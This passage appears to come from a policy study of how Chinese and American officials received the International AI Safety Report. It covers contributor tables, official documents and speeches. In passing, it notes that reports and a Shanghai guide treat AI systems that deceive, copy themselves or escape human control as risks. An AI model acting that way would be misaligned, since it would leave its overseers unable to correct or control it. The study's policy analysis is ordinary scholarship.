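Zeng's most interesting post may be at the World Internet Conference, where he has co-chaired the committee on AI since 2024. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's lead AI regulator, organises this forum, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #24*. The newsletter also describes a report for the forum, led by Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, with contributions from about 40 experts from China and abroad. It covers cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, much as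 the Report does, and warns that advancing AI puts "even human survival" at risk. But it also criticises the limiting of cross-border safety testing to a small group of countries, and calls for an arrangement centred on the UN. According to the World Internet Conference (2026), Zeng chaired a meeting of more than 50 experts in March 2026 on the framework for a report on frontier AI. This was probably the same report.

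Chinese officials who want a scientific warning about advanced AI can therefore get one from a forum their own regulator runs, with the same scientist involved. Because Zeng knows the Report's findings well, this makes it easier for them to reach Beijing, but it also gives Beijing less reason to cite the Report by name.

A nomination like his is quite normal for China. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, explain that policy ideas there often spread mainly through academics, who frequently advise senior leaders. They describe the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 mainly to represent China in international discussions of AI. Its leaders are well-connected experts, and its exact relationship to the government is unclear. Sending such people lets Beijing hear the discussion and raise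 its concerns without any official having to take a position.

Zeng's place on the panel is good evidence that someone in the Chinese government was content for him to take part. The British lists attribute the choice to China as a whole and don't show which ministry made it or whether he had instructions. He can probably tell the writers which passages would annoy Beijing, but he can't promise that Beijing will accept the rest.

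### Saif Khan

The United States, by contrast, first nominated a serving official, Saif Khan, the Commerce Secretary's senior adviser for critical and emerging technologies. According to *Saif Khan*, his biography on the website of IFP, the think tank where he now works, he became the Secretary's principal adviser on AI policy and coordinated that policy for the department. He has degrees in physics and law. He had worked on semiconductors, AI and quantum technology at the National Security Council, and had advised the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. He specialised in technology competition with China more than in the safety of AI systems.

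Khan was much closer to senior government decision-makers than Zeng was. He could brief a member of the cabinet on a draft, and his comments were more likely to reflect his government's views. But the rules gave his comments no more weight than anyone else's, and they did not commit his department to anything, just as the Kenyan official's comments did not commit Kenya.

Khan's influence at home also depended on who was in office. The Biden administration left office on 20 January 2025, and the 2025 edition came out nine days later with Khan still listed. His listing is therefore evidence of what the Biden administration wanted, but not of what its successor wanted. The new administration had a Commerce Department lawyer on the panel by July 2025 and no nominee in the 2026 edition. Zeng's advisory posts date mostly from 2018 to 2021 and did not depend on an election.

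The US government also had a less formal link to the work through Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. He was a senior adviser on the interim report before he joined the US AI Safety Institute, the government body that then tested advanced models. So someone in the US government knew the drafts well, regardless of what the official nominee did with them.

### Where the contributors work

Each edition lists its contributors and, in nearly every case, their employers. This makes it possible to check part of the objection that Western institutions shape the Report. The table follows these rules:

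- Panel members count under the government that nominated them. Nominees of the EU, the UN and the OECD count as "elsewhere".
- Writers and senior advisers count under the country of the institution they list, whatever their nationality. A Chinese scientist at Stanford would count as American, and one at the International Monetary Fund as "elsewhere".
- Hong Kong has its own column, because adding two people to a Chinese total of four would change it a lot.
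- People who had since changed jobs count under the place where they worked when they contributed.
- "Writers" includes the scientific lead and the lead writers. The table leaves out the Chair, the secretariat and, for 2026, two advisers to the Chair.
- Reviewers are the organisations thanked for comments, counted by headquarters. Google DeepMind counts as British although an American company owns it.

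| Edition and group | Mainland China | Hong Kong | United States | United Kingdom | Elsewhere or unclear | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interim 2024: panel | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 29 | 32 |
| Interim 2024: writers | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 4 | 17 |
| Interim 2024: senior advisers | 2 | 1 | 10 | 5 | 8 | 26 |
| Interim 2024: reviewers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2025: panel | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 33 |
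| 2025: writers | 1 | 1 | 16 | 5 | 7 | 30 |
| 2025: senior advisers | 2 | 1 | 11 | 5 | 13 | 32 |
| 2025: reviewers | 1 | 0 | 10 | 7 | 15 | 33 |
| 2026: panel | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 30 | 32 |
| 2026: writers | 1 | 0 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 33 |
| 2026: senior advisers | 2 | 0 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 24 |
| 2026: reviewers | 0 | 0 | 11 | 7 | 30 | 48 |

The rows for reviewers are less exact than the others because the lists give no countries for the reviewing organisations, and several of these work in more than one country. The 2026 edition also thanks 71 individual reviewers without naming their employers, so the table omits them.

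People at American and British institutions made up about two thirds of the writers in each edition (11 of 17, then 21 of 30, then 22 of 33). Britain drew level with the United States in 2026. Most of the other writers worked in Canada or continental Europe. Mainland China had one writer each time, so its share fell from 6 percent to 3 percent as the group grew.

In all three editions, the same four people fill all of mainland China's places on the panel, in the writing group and among the senior advisers: Zeng, Kwan Yee Ng, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang.

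Ng, the only writer, works for Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing that specialises in AI safety and governance. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng* describes her as a senior programme manager who handles the organisation's work with the UN, the AI summits and unofficial talks between experts from different countries. Before that she worked with Wang Jisi, a scholar of international relations at Peking University. She is well placed to explain Chinese policy to the other writers, and their countries' policies to people in Beijing. But her background is in policy, and none of the writers comes from a Chinese AI company or a mainland university's computer science department.

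Yao and Zhang, the senior advisers, are both at Tsinghua University. Yao is China's only Turing Award winner and, according to Singer and colleagues, a leading figure in the China AI Safety and Development Association. Leila Khalatbari and Pascale Fung of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology worked on the interim report and the 2025 edition, Khalatbari as a writer and Fung as a senior adviser. Neither took part in 2026.

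Chinese companies have been even less involved. Zhipu, which develops AI models, reviewed the 2025 edition but is not on the 2026 list of reviewers, and no other Chinese company is on either list. The second key update, of November 2025, had 13 writers, none of them at a Chinese institution, although Yao and Zhang were still senior advisers.

### Western writers and Western governments

China has as many seats as Britain on the panel but far fewer in the writing group, and an official in Beijing who complained about this would have a point. *One Venue, Two Conferences* (Zhao and Gu, 2022) reports that Chinese institutions produced 13.6 percent of the papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2020. At that rate, the group of 33 writers would include four or five people from Chinese institutions instead of one. The comparison is crude, since the Report also draws on policy research and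 on safety research, a fairly small field whose centres are probably more Western than those of AI research as a whole. Even so, one writer is very few for the country with the second-largest AI industry.

Influence could also be measured by counting the Chinese papers in the Report's references, but a low number would be hard to interpret. Zhao and Gu mapped citations at NeurIPS and found that American and European institutions cite Chinese work less than expected, and that Chinese institutions do the same with American and European work. Writers who followed the habits of their field would therefore cite too little Chinese research without meaning to exclude it. Important Chinese results do appear in the Report. In his note at the front of the 2025 edition, Bengio mentions R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as a sign that researchers were making advanced AI cheaper to run.

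The table also doesn't show differences between people in the same column. Stuart Russell of Berkeley has warned for years that humanity could lose control of AI, while Arvind Narayanan of Princeton thinks many such fears are exaggerated. Both count as American senior advisers. Scott Singer counts as an American writer of the 2026 edition, although he studies Chinese AI policy and co-wrote the study of China's AI safety association. The lists also don't show who drafted which section or whose comments changed it. One well-informed writer could have more effect on a chapter about international risks than ten others who worked on something else.

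The organisers argue in their defence that the writers answer to no government. Bengio wrote in both the interim report and the 2025 edition that Britain's agreement to the scientists' "complete independence" was important to him. The UK government adds that he and the panel agreed the rules together, which would mean that Zeng and Khan accepted an arrangement giving Bengio the last word. This helps the organisers' case, but perhaps only a little, because Britain published the rules on the day it announced the panel and the members may have had little chance to change them.

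The organisers have also brought in reviewers from more organisations and countries. The interim report thanked five organisations, all British. By 2026 the list had grown to 48, including groups from Kenya, India, Rwanda and Türkiye, and major companies from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

This defence is fairly convincing against the charge that Western *governments* control the text. Most of the American and British writers work at universities, think tanks and research institutes, and nothing in the lists suggests that they took instructions. But independence from governments doesn't make the group internationally balanced. An official in Beijing could accept everything the organisers say and still think that people trained in Western institutions decided which risks deserved a chapter. Bengio appoints the writers, so he could answer much of this complaint by recruiting several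 more from Chinese universities and companies, without asking any government's permission.

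## How Beijing received the first report, 2025

On 10 February 2025, twelve days after the 2025 edition came out, Bengio sat on a panel with Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister and ambassador to Britain, at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. According to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*, Fu thanked him for a "very, very long" document. She said the Chinese translation ran to about 400 pages and admitted that she hadn't finished it.

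Fu no longer held government office. She leads the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University, which has long held talks with American think tanks on AI and national security, as Singer and colleagues note. She knows the government's positions well and spent much of the panel explaining them, but nothing she said there counts as official use of the Report.

Her centre's own account is warmer and leaves out the joke. In Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance at the Paris AI Summit* (2025), she says that the Report "received much attention in China" and calls one of its sentences thought-provoking. Fu repeated both points in an article, *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (2025). The Chinese version of the centre's account, *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025), says only that the Report "received attention"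 (受到关注), though it does describe the discussion as serious but not without humour.

The joke and the compliment are compatible, since few people finish 400 pages in twelve days. The UK government's Chinese version covered only the executive summary, so if Fu's figure is right, somebody had translated the whole text within two weeks, evidently because someone wanted to read it. It is unclear who did this, and software could have done most of the translation.

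Fu's praise committed her to very little. She picked a sentence saying that the choices of societies and governments will decide where AI leads, and a government can accept that without accepting any finding about weapons or loss of control. She disagreed with Bengio when the panel turned to open-source models, where China had something to lose because its companies mostly release models of this kind. Fu argued that they are safer because outsiders can find and fix their faults. Bengio replied that criminals can misuse them, though he conceded that problems were easier to spot in DeepSeek's assistant than in ChatGPT.

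Fu thought the main obstacle to cooperation was political. She said Chinese scientists and their foreign peers were "broadly aligned" on AI safety, but American efforts to block China's technology had damaged relations. Zhao, in *China, US should fight rogue AI risks together*, quotes her warning that if the two countries could not work together, the machine would probably win.

### What the official documents cite

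Beijing published two major documents on AI governance in 2025. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) came out on 26 July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's main AI event. Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, a guide to risks and countermeasures, followed on 15 September. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) analyses the framework at length.

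China also forwarded the Action Plan to the UN with a letter, published in *Carta de fecha 30 de julio de 2025 dirigida al Secretario General* (United Nations, 2025). In November it submitted *Contribution by China* (UN CSTD, 2025) to the UN's commission on science and technology for development.

The Report's Chinese title is 国际人工智能安全报告, and an official document that relied on it would probably use those words.

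| Official texts of 2025 | Name the Report? | Share its risk categories? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan | No | Hardly |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | No citation known | Yes, several |
| Foreign ministry statements | None found | Only in general terms |
| Papers for the UN | No citation known | Only in general terms |

The Action Plan has 13 points, most of them about development: infrastructure, data, energy and help for poorer countries. Its point on safety calls for risk assessments, a testing system, and ways to share information about threats and respond to emergencies. It does not mention biological weapons or loss of human control.

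The document's omission of the Report is still informative, because its drafters were thinking about scientific assessment. They called for the UN Panel to start work early but did not mention the Report as a stopgap, although the Panel had no members until February 2026.

It is a little uncertain how fully the plan represents the government's position. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter on the Shanghai conference, notes that the plan was released in the conference's name and that no ministry was publicly assigned to implement it. But China sent it to the UN four days later, so Beijing was content to present it abroad as its own.

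A search for the Report's Chinese title together with the foreign ministry's name (外交部) found no ministry page that mentions the Report. Chinese officials did discuss severe AI risks that year. In March, the ambassador to Washington, Xie Feng, warned that AI could open Pandora's box. In April, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, held a study session on AI, and the official summary referred to "unprecedented risks and challenges". Singer and colleagues report both statements but don't trace either to the Report.

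One search can miss mentions of the report, and some speeches are never published in full. The organisers of the Shanghai conference, for example, published only a summary of Premier Li Qiang's opening speech. The Action Plan's omission of the report is better evidence, because the plan's full text is public.

China's November 2025 submission to the UN commission still opens with its own Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles issued in October 2023. The Initiative came out a few weeks before the Bletchley summit and could not have cited the report, which had not yet been commissioned.

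### Shared risks in Framework 2.0

Framework 2.0 comes much closer to the Report in content. The Cyberspace Administration of China guided the work, and two bodies under it published the framework: TC260, a committee that writes many of China's technical AI standards, and the national computer emergency response centre. Experts from research institutes, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei, contributed. Lin (2025) writes in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, an article in a state science newspaper, that the Chinese government drafted the framework with such organisations.

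The Framework isn't binding, but companies have reason to read it. Four months after version 1.0 came out, TC260 published a draft plan of the technical standards needed to implement it, and some of the standards on labelling AI-generated content have since taken effect.

Version 2.0 covers nearly 30 risks. Several of the additions would look familiar to a reader of the Report:

- Extremists could use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. Developers should keep sensitive material of this kind out of training data.
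- AI could sharply reduce the demand for traditional labour.
- People could lose control of advanced systems, so developers should consider "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations.

Sheehan and Singer do not mention the Report in their account of where the Framework came from, so the case for influence rests on the resemblance between the two documents, which has several other possible explanations. The Framework's text may still refer to the Report somewhere.

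The most obvious source is the Framework's own previous version, from September 2024. Version 2.0 keeps its overall structure, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) came out four months before the Report's 2025 edition, and its introduction describes it as a way to implement China's own 2023 Initiative. The Report's interim version had been available since May 2024, so it could have had some influence, but the dates don't suggest that the Report was the main source.

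Chinese interest in human control also predates the Report. In 2021 the Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms in which it called for AI to remain under human control, and Fu had led work on principles for safe and controllable AI as early as 2019.

The usual Chinese term for loss of control is 失控 (shīkòng). According to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), Chinese literature had no established definition of it for AI. In ordinary use it can mean that people have lost command of a machine or that the machine has stopped working as its rules require. A faulty chatbot would fit the second meaning, while an AI system that evades its developers would fit both and is much closer to the Report's concern.

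Chinese commentators explained the Framework without drawing on the Report. China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote on the Cyberspace Administration's website that one aim of the Framework was to protect humanity's long-term survival. Another expert, Hong, told China Daily that the Framework brought China further into line with international norms, but gave as examples "trustworthy AI" and "AI for good", phrases used in dozens of international documents.

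The passage on open models is perhaps the best evidence of real convergence. Framework 2.0 warns that open-source foundation models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". Bengio had raised a similar objection with Fu in Paris seven months earlier, and the warning is inconvenient for Chinese companies. Sheehan and Singer call the passage the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from such models, but they are unsatisfied with its proposed remedy, which is to better assess how security flaws spread from one model to another.

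They put the change down to how quickly Chinese developers had been releasing open models. Chinese experts could therefore have reached Bengio's conclusion by looking at their own industry. The passage is thus weak evidence that the Report influenced Beijing. But it may be a good sign for common technical ground, because a government is less likely to abandon a finding its own experts reached than one it borrowed from a foreign report.

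### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Much of China's work on severe AI risks happens in institutions that have close ties to the government but don't speak for it. The most relevant is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents China abroad.

China had a practical reason to create its own AI safety institute. In November 2024 the US Commerce Department had hosted the first meeting of an international network of these institutes, which are government-backed bodies that study or test advanced AI. The network had ten members, including the United States, Britain and the EU. A few Chinese experts attended some meetings, but China was not a member. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) suggests that this was at least partly because China had no institute, although the organisers may also have preferred to work with like-minded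 countries.

The Association brings together eight existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the institute where Yi Zeng works. Just before the launch, its website was only in English and had many broken links. Singer and colleagues found no sign of a separate budget or staff, whereas Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and had more than 100 people. The Association doesn't appear to test AI models itself, though several of its members do.

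Its English name puts safety before development, but its Chinese name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues think the difference may be deliberate, to stress safety to foreigners and development at home.

The Association launched in Paris on 11 February, the day after Fu's panel. A document from the event calls for scientific consensus on risks and "red lines", early warnings about AI systems that could threaten human existence, and government support for expert panels that would identify and assess global AI risks. The part that Singer and colleagues reprint does not mention the Report, which had been published less than two weeks earlier and already contained much of this work.

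The people behind the Association must have known about the Report, since Zeng and Andrew Yao, who both helped to build the Association, had contributed to it. The document doesn't reject cooperation outside the UN, since it proposes that safety institutes around the world work alongside the UN. It may have been meant to present Chinese proposals without tying them to a British project, or it may have been finished before the Report came out.

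At the Shanghai conference in July, Huo Fupeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said that several institutions had founded the Association "with the support of the government". According to Concordia AI, no official had confirmed this publicly before.

Huo was speaking at the Association's three-hour session on development and safety. Bengio also spoke there, and gave a keynote at the conference's main forum, which several ministries backed. Chinese organisers were willing to give the Report's chair a prominent platform, but he is also one of the world's best-known computer scientists, so the invitation is better evidence of their regard for him than of their regard for the Report.

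The conference also gave officials another domestic warning that they could cite instead of the Report. Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist who had briefed the Politburo in April, told the main forum that AI that controls its own training could develop beyond what humans can predict and control.

It is hard to tell how much such warnings affect policy. Academics often advise senior leaders, but Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* suggests that much of the academic debate has had limited influence on policymaking. Framework 2.0 is a sign that some of it does influence policy. But in 2025 the Chinese government was also promoting AI throughout the economy, and it had not required rigorous testing for catastrophic risks.

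### A safety framework from Shanghai and a citation from Wuzhen

In July 2025, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI published what may be the Chinese text most like the Report, a guide for developers of "general-purpose AI models". The Report uses the same term for its subject. The guide sets red lines and early warning signs for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, deception by AI systems, and systems that copy themselves or conduct AI research without control. In a companion study, researchers checked 18 advanced models against these limits.

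The Report could plausibly have influenced the guide through Kwan Yee Ng, one of the Report's writers, who works at Concordia AI. But the newsletter compares the guide to the safety frameworks of AI companies around the world, which are probably a closer model. Those frameworks set thresholds at which a developer has to act, while the Report only reviews the evidence.

Of the Chinese institutional documents examined here, only the World Internet Conference's report on global AI governance is known to name the Report. Zeng led the conference's report with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and it came out at the Wuzhen summit on 8 November 2025. In a section on risks that could threaten global security or human survival, Zeng, Wang and colleagues write that the Report encourages scientists from different countries to assess the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI together. A footnote gives the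 full reference.

The mention is favourable but short. It appears in a list of existing efforts, alongside UN talks on autonomous weapons and the agreement between the Chinese and American leaders that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The writers don't use any of the Report's findings as evidence. For future work, they give the main scientific role to the UN Panel, which would help identify and grade new risks. Experts would discuss the routine risks, and the most serious would go to senior officials or heads of government.

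The conference is close to the state. According to China Daily, its founders include the computer emergency response centre that co-published Framework 2.0. Contributors to its report include people from state-owned telecoms companies and from the website of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. Referring to the International AI Safety Report was therefore evidently acceptable among people with these state and party ties.

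Zeng's citation is weak evidence that the Report had gained a following in Beijing. He had advised on the Report, and promoting it is part of his role as China's nominee. Most of the drafting team came from his own institutes or the university attached to the academy where he works. A citation from officials with no part in the Report would be much stronger evidence.

### Explaining the silence

Censorship is a poor explanation for why officials did not name the Report. Fu praised it by name in Chinese, Zeng cited it, and scholars at Fudan University openly discussed the next edition (Liu and Yuan, 2026, *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report*). Officials could have named it too, so they either saw no use in doing so or had a reason not to.

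Chinese officials may have quietly accepted the Report, but the public record would look the same if they had never opened it. China kept its nominee on the panel, no attack on the Report by a serving Chinese official has come to light, and Chinese experts and standards bodies increasingly wrote about the same risks. The only real test of acceptance would have been a choice between a finding and Beijing's own interests, and nothing in 2025 forced that choice.

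A preference for the UN explains more, at least in diplomatic documents. Beijing has had success there. Fu pointed out that in 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-led resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, which more than 140 states supported. If Beijing wanted the UN Panel to become the main scientific authority on AI, it had little reason to promote a British-backed rival just as the panel was getting started. But the preference has limits, since China signed the Bletchley Declaration and backed an association designed to work with foreign safety institutes.

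Taking part also required very little of China, and Zeng's place on the panel let Beijing see the drafts early. Singer and colleagues think the government supported the Association mainly because it wanted a role in global discussions, and only partly because it feared catastrophic risks. The same motive would explain why China kept taking part in the Report but did so little with it.

The last two explanations are compatible and probably account for most of China's response. China took part because doing so required little of it, and kept quiet because it wanted the UN to lead. Some in China, particularly the experts who worked on Framework 2.0, may also have quietly accepted the science, but the evidence for this is weaker. Internal briefings could change this assessment, but even a Chinese negotiator who knows the Report well might refuse to treat it as the starting point for talks.

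## How Washington received the first report, 2025

The Trump administration set its AI policy before the 2025 edition came out. Donald Trump cancelled Joe Biden's AI safety policies on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. According to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), he signed an executive order on 23 January that called for America to keep its dominance in AI and required an action plan. The Report came out on 29 January and still listed Saif Khan, the Biden administration's nominee, among its advisers. The new policy therefore can't have been a response to the published Report, and officials who never mentioned it may have been busy with plans they already had.

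### "Backed" by the United States and China

The Associated Press' *General purpose AI could lead to array of new risks* (2025), however, described the Report as "backed by 30 countries including the U.S. and China" and as a rare case of cooperation between the two. The UK government used stronger language in *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, a press release from the same day. It said that more than 30 countries, including China and the United States, had "mandated" the Report, and that 30 countries had put forward its 100 experts.

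The last claim is wrong. Governments and three international bodies put forward the 33 panel members, and Bengio appointed the writers. "Mandated" fairly describes what the Biden administration did, since it agreed at Bletchley in 2023 to support such a review. But supporting a study is different from accepting its findings in 2025. The only ministers who wrote a foreword were French and British. The Trump administration took office nine days before publication and had done nothing visible to endorse the Report, though a newspaper reader could easily have concluded that it had.

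The Associated Press reported that the organisers meant the Report to outlast changes of government such as the one in Washington. It also noted that Trump had not moved to close the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute.

### Vance in Paris

The new administration's first public occasion to comment on the Report was the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February. Vice President JD Vance led a delegation that included Lynne Parker and Sriram Krishnan of the White House science office. The AI Safety Institute's technical staff did not go, according to Reuters' *Trump’s Paris AI summit delegation won’t include AI Safety Institute staff*, which relied on three unnamed sources. The absent staff were probably the American officials best able to discuss the Report's technical content.

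American officials might not have had much chance to discuss the Report at the Paris summit. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, written for the British defence think tank RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who later led the World Internet Conference's report with Yi Zeng, complains that discussion of the Report ended up in a back room. France was more responsible for this than Washington, since it ran the summit and had widened its subject from safety to innovation and investment. Yet the French minister for AI had co-signed the Report's foreword, promising that the Report would lay the foundation for important discussions at the summit.

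Vance spoke on 11 February, the day after Fu Ying's exchange with Bengio. He began by saying that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he then set out the administration's programme, which was to keep American AI the world's "gold standard", avoid excessive regulation, keep AI free of ideological bias and make it a source of jobs. He did not mention the Report in this part of the speech, the first seven of its fifteen minutes.

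Elsewhere in the speech, Vance said that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). He also said that this did not mean all concerns about safety "go out the window", according to *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, an approving opinion piece (Hodges, 2025).

Most of this was about what governments should do. Vance mainly criticized European laws, in particular the Digital Services Act and the GDPR, the EU's privacy regulation. The Report doesn't recommend any policy, so a government could accept every finding in it and still think those laws were bad.

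Jobs were an exception. Vance said that AI would make people more productive and would "never replace human beings". The 2025 edition predicted that general-purpose AI would displace workers in a range of jobs, and reported that researchers disagreed about whether new jobs would make up for the loss. Vance presented one side as certain. He gave no evidence and did not say whose view he was rejecting, so his claim looks more like a political promise than a considered objection to the Report.

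His remarks on China may have been worse news for the Report than his remarks on safety. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) reports that, without naming Beijing, he warned that countries buying cheap technology from authoritarian regimes were chaining themselves to a master who wanted to seize their information infrastructure. An administration that talks about China this way is unlikely to treat Chinese experts' help with a document as a selling point.

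### The statement that Washington did not sign

The summit ended with a Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence. Fifty-eight countries, including China, signed it, as did the EU and the African Union Commission. The United States and Britain did not sign.

The statement's signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety and reaffirm their commitment to start the UN Panel. But the full text, published by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada, does not name the Report, which the Bletchley summit had commissioned and which had come out thirteen days earlier. Declining to sign the statement should therefore not be treated as a refusal of the Report.

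The list of signatories also suggests that countries saw no contradiction between supporting the Report and not signing the statement. Of the 30 countries with a nominee in the 2025 edition, 24 signed. The other six were the United States, Britain, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. Britain was running the Report's secretariat at the time, and Israel, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye still had panel members in July.

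Washington's reasons for not signing the Paris summit declaration are not entirely clear. Reuters' *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* noted that the United States did not immediately give any. DGA Group's *Paris AI Action Summit Nationalism Beats Out Multilateralism* (2025) collected press reports that American officials objected to the words "inclusive and sustainable" and to passages on AI's environmental costs and the UN. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in *The Times* that the United States had also demanded that the statement leave out existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

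Only the last of these objections is close to the Report's subject. The signed text does not mention existential risk, though it mentions the environment and the UN. If *The Times* was right, Washington got what it wanted on existential risk and still did not sign, so its other objections presumably mattered more. The organisers may also never have planned to mention existential risk, since, according to RUSI, delegates heard from the opening address onwards that it was science fiction.

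Britain's explanation is further reason to treat the two refusals separately. A spokesman for the prime minister said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security. Britain seems to have wanted the statement to say more about the subjects the Report covers, whereas the United States, by most accounts, objected to how much it said about other subjects.

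### The AI Safety Institute gets a new name

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had long used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). The statement does not mention the Report, although the department had supplied the American nominee.

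The change of name is weak evidence about Washington's view of the Report. The British institute that houses the Report's secretariat was also called the AI Safety Institute in January 2025, and it kept its role in the Report after soon replacing "Safety" with "Security". The planned work of the American body, CAISI, is more informative. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with AI developers and lead unclassified tests of their models, concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The 2025 edition covers all of these.

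The word "demonstrable" marks a difference from the Report, which also covers risks with thinner evidence, above all loss of control. Lutnick's department in effect chose to concentrate on the risks it could already demonstrate. The Report leaves that policy choice open, and someone could make it after reading the whole document carefully.

CAISI was also to compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, look for hidden backdoors in foreign models and represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. The Report would be little help with this work. The day after Lutnick's announcement, the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observed that federal policy appeared to be shifting from the Biden administration's focus on safety towards security.

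### The AI Action Plan

The action plan that Trump ordered in January came out in July. It was the administration's fullest statement of AI policy that year, and the Report does not appear in its footnotes or in its sections on research, security and diplomacy.

This omission may mean little, because the drafters cited nothing from outside the American government. Each of the 30 footnotes cites an American law, a presidential order or memorandum, a speech by Vance or a federal agency publication. The Report's absence from China's action plan, published the same month, is more telling, because the Chinese drafters did discuss international scientific assessment.

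The plan and the 2025 edition overlap a good deal in substance. The left column below lists subjects from the edition, which Bengio chaired, and the right column lists what the White House proposed to do about them.

| Subject in the 2025 edition | Proposals in the AI Action Plan |
| --- | --- |
| Cyberattacks | Test the most advanced models with their developers; share warnings with operators of critical infrastructure |
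| Biological and chemical weapons | Test models; make federally funded laboratories use DNA suppliers that screen orders and customers |
| Poor understanding and control of models | Fund research on how models work and how to control them |
| Jobs | Study job losses and pay for retraining, while insisting that AI will complement workers |
| Manipulation of opinion, bias, environmental harm | Remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from a federal guide to AI risks |
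| Open-weight models | Encourage them |

The White House and the Report agree most closely on the state of the science. The White House states that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that developers often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer. The Report had reached much the same conclusion. It also raised the concern that people could lose control of advanced systems, whereas the White House treats unpredictability mainly as an obstacle to using AI in defence and other work where lives are at stake. To address this, the White House proposes a research programme under the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA.

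The proposal on DNA is perhaps the best sign that officials took one of these risks, AI-assisted biological weapons, seriously. In a plan largely about removing regulation, the White House asked for an enforceable requirement on laboratories and rejected relying on their word. The 2025 International AI Safety Report found that models could give step-by-step plans for making biological weapons, but that it was unclear how well those plans addressed the practical difficulties.

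None of this shows that the Report influenced the plan. As with China's Framework 2.0, both documents could have drawn on the same research, and the American government had its own sources. The White House reasoned that because American models were ahead, their risks previewed what adversaries would soon have. Officials who think this way will want to test the newest American models themselves. The Report could offer them only a summary of research published up to December 2024, which was more than seven months old by July. In Cash and colleagues' terms, it was credible enough but not very relevant.

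The Report conflicted more sharply with the administration's position on subjects that the administration did not want to treat as AI risks at all. The plan calls for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its framework for managing AI risks. The 2025 edition has sections on manipulation of public opinion, bias and risks to the environment. The White House did not argue that the evidence in these areas was wrong. But the Report's coverage of subjects that the White House wanted removed from NIST's framework may have discouraged some federal officials from citing it even on other subjects, such as cyberattacks.

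The White House and the Report also differ on open-weight models. The Report devotes a section to how these models affect AI risks. The White House praises them for helping start-ups, businesses and academic researchers and wants American ones to become global standards, but its section on them does not discuss misuse. China's Framework 2.0 does discuss misuse, so it is closer to the Report on this subject.

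### International rules and the American seat

There is much stronger evidence that Washington rejected international rules for AI than that it rejected the Report's findings. Under the heading of countering Chinese influence, the White House lists international bodies that have proposed AI frameworks or strategies, including the UN, the OECD, the G7 and the G20. It complains that too many of these efforts have promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct with cultural agendas, or have been influenced by Chinese companies that want to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

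The Report is not on the list, although the UN and the OECD both had members on its panel. The complaint about regulation doesn't fit the Report, which recommends none. The complaint about China doesn't fit either, because the Report sets no standards and only two of its 30 writers worked in mainland China or Hong Kong, too few to control the text. A hostile official could still have objected that the findings, even if all correct, would help other governments justify regulation.

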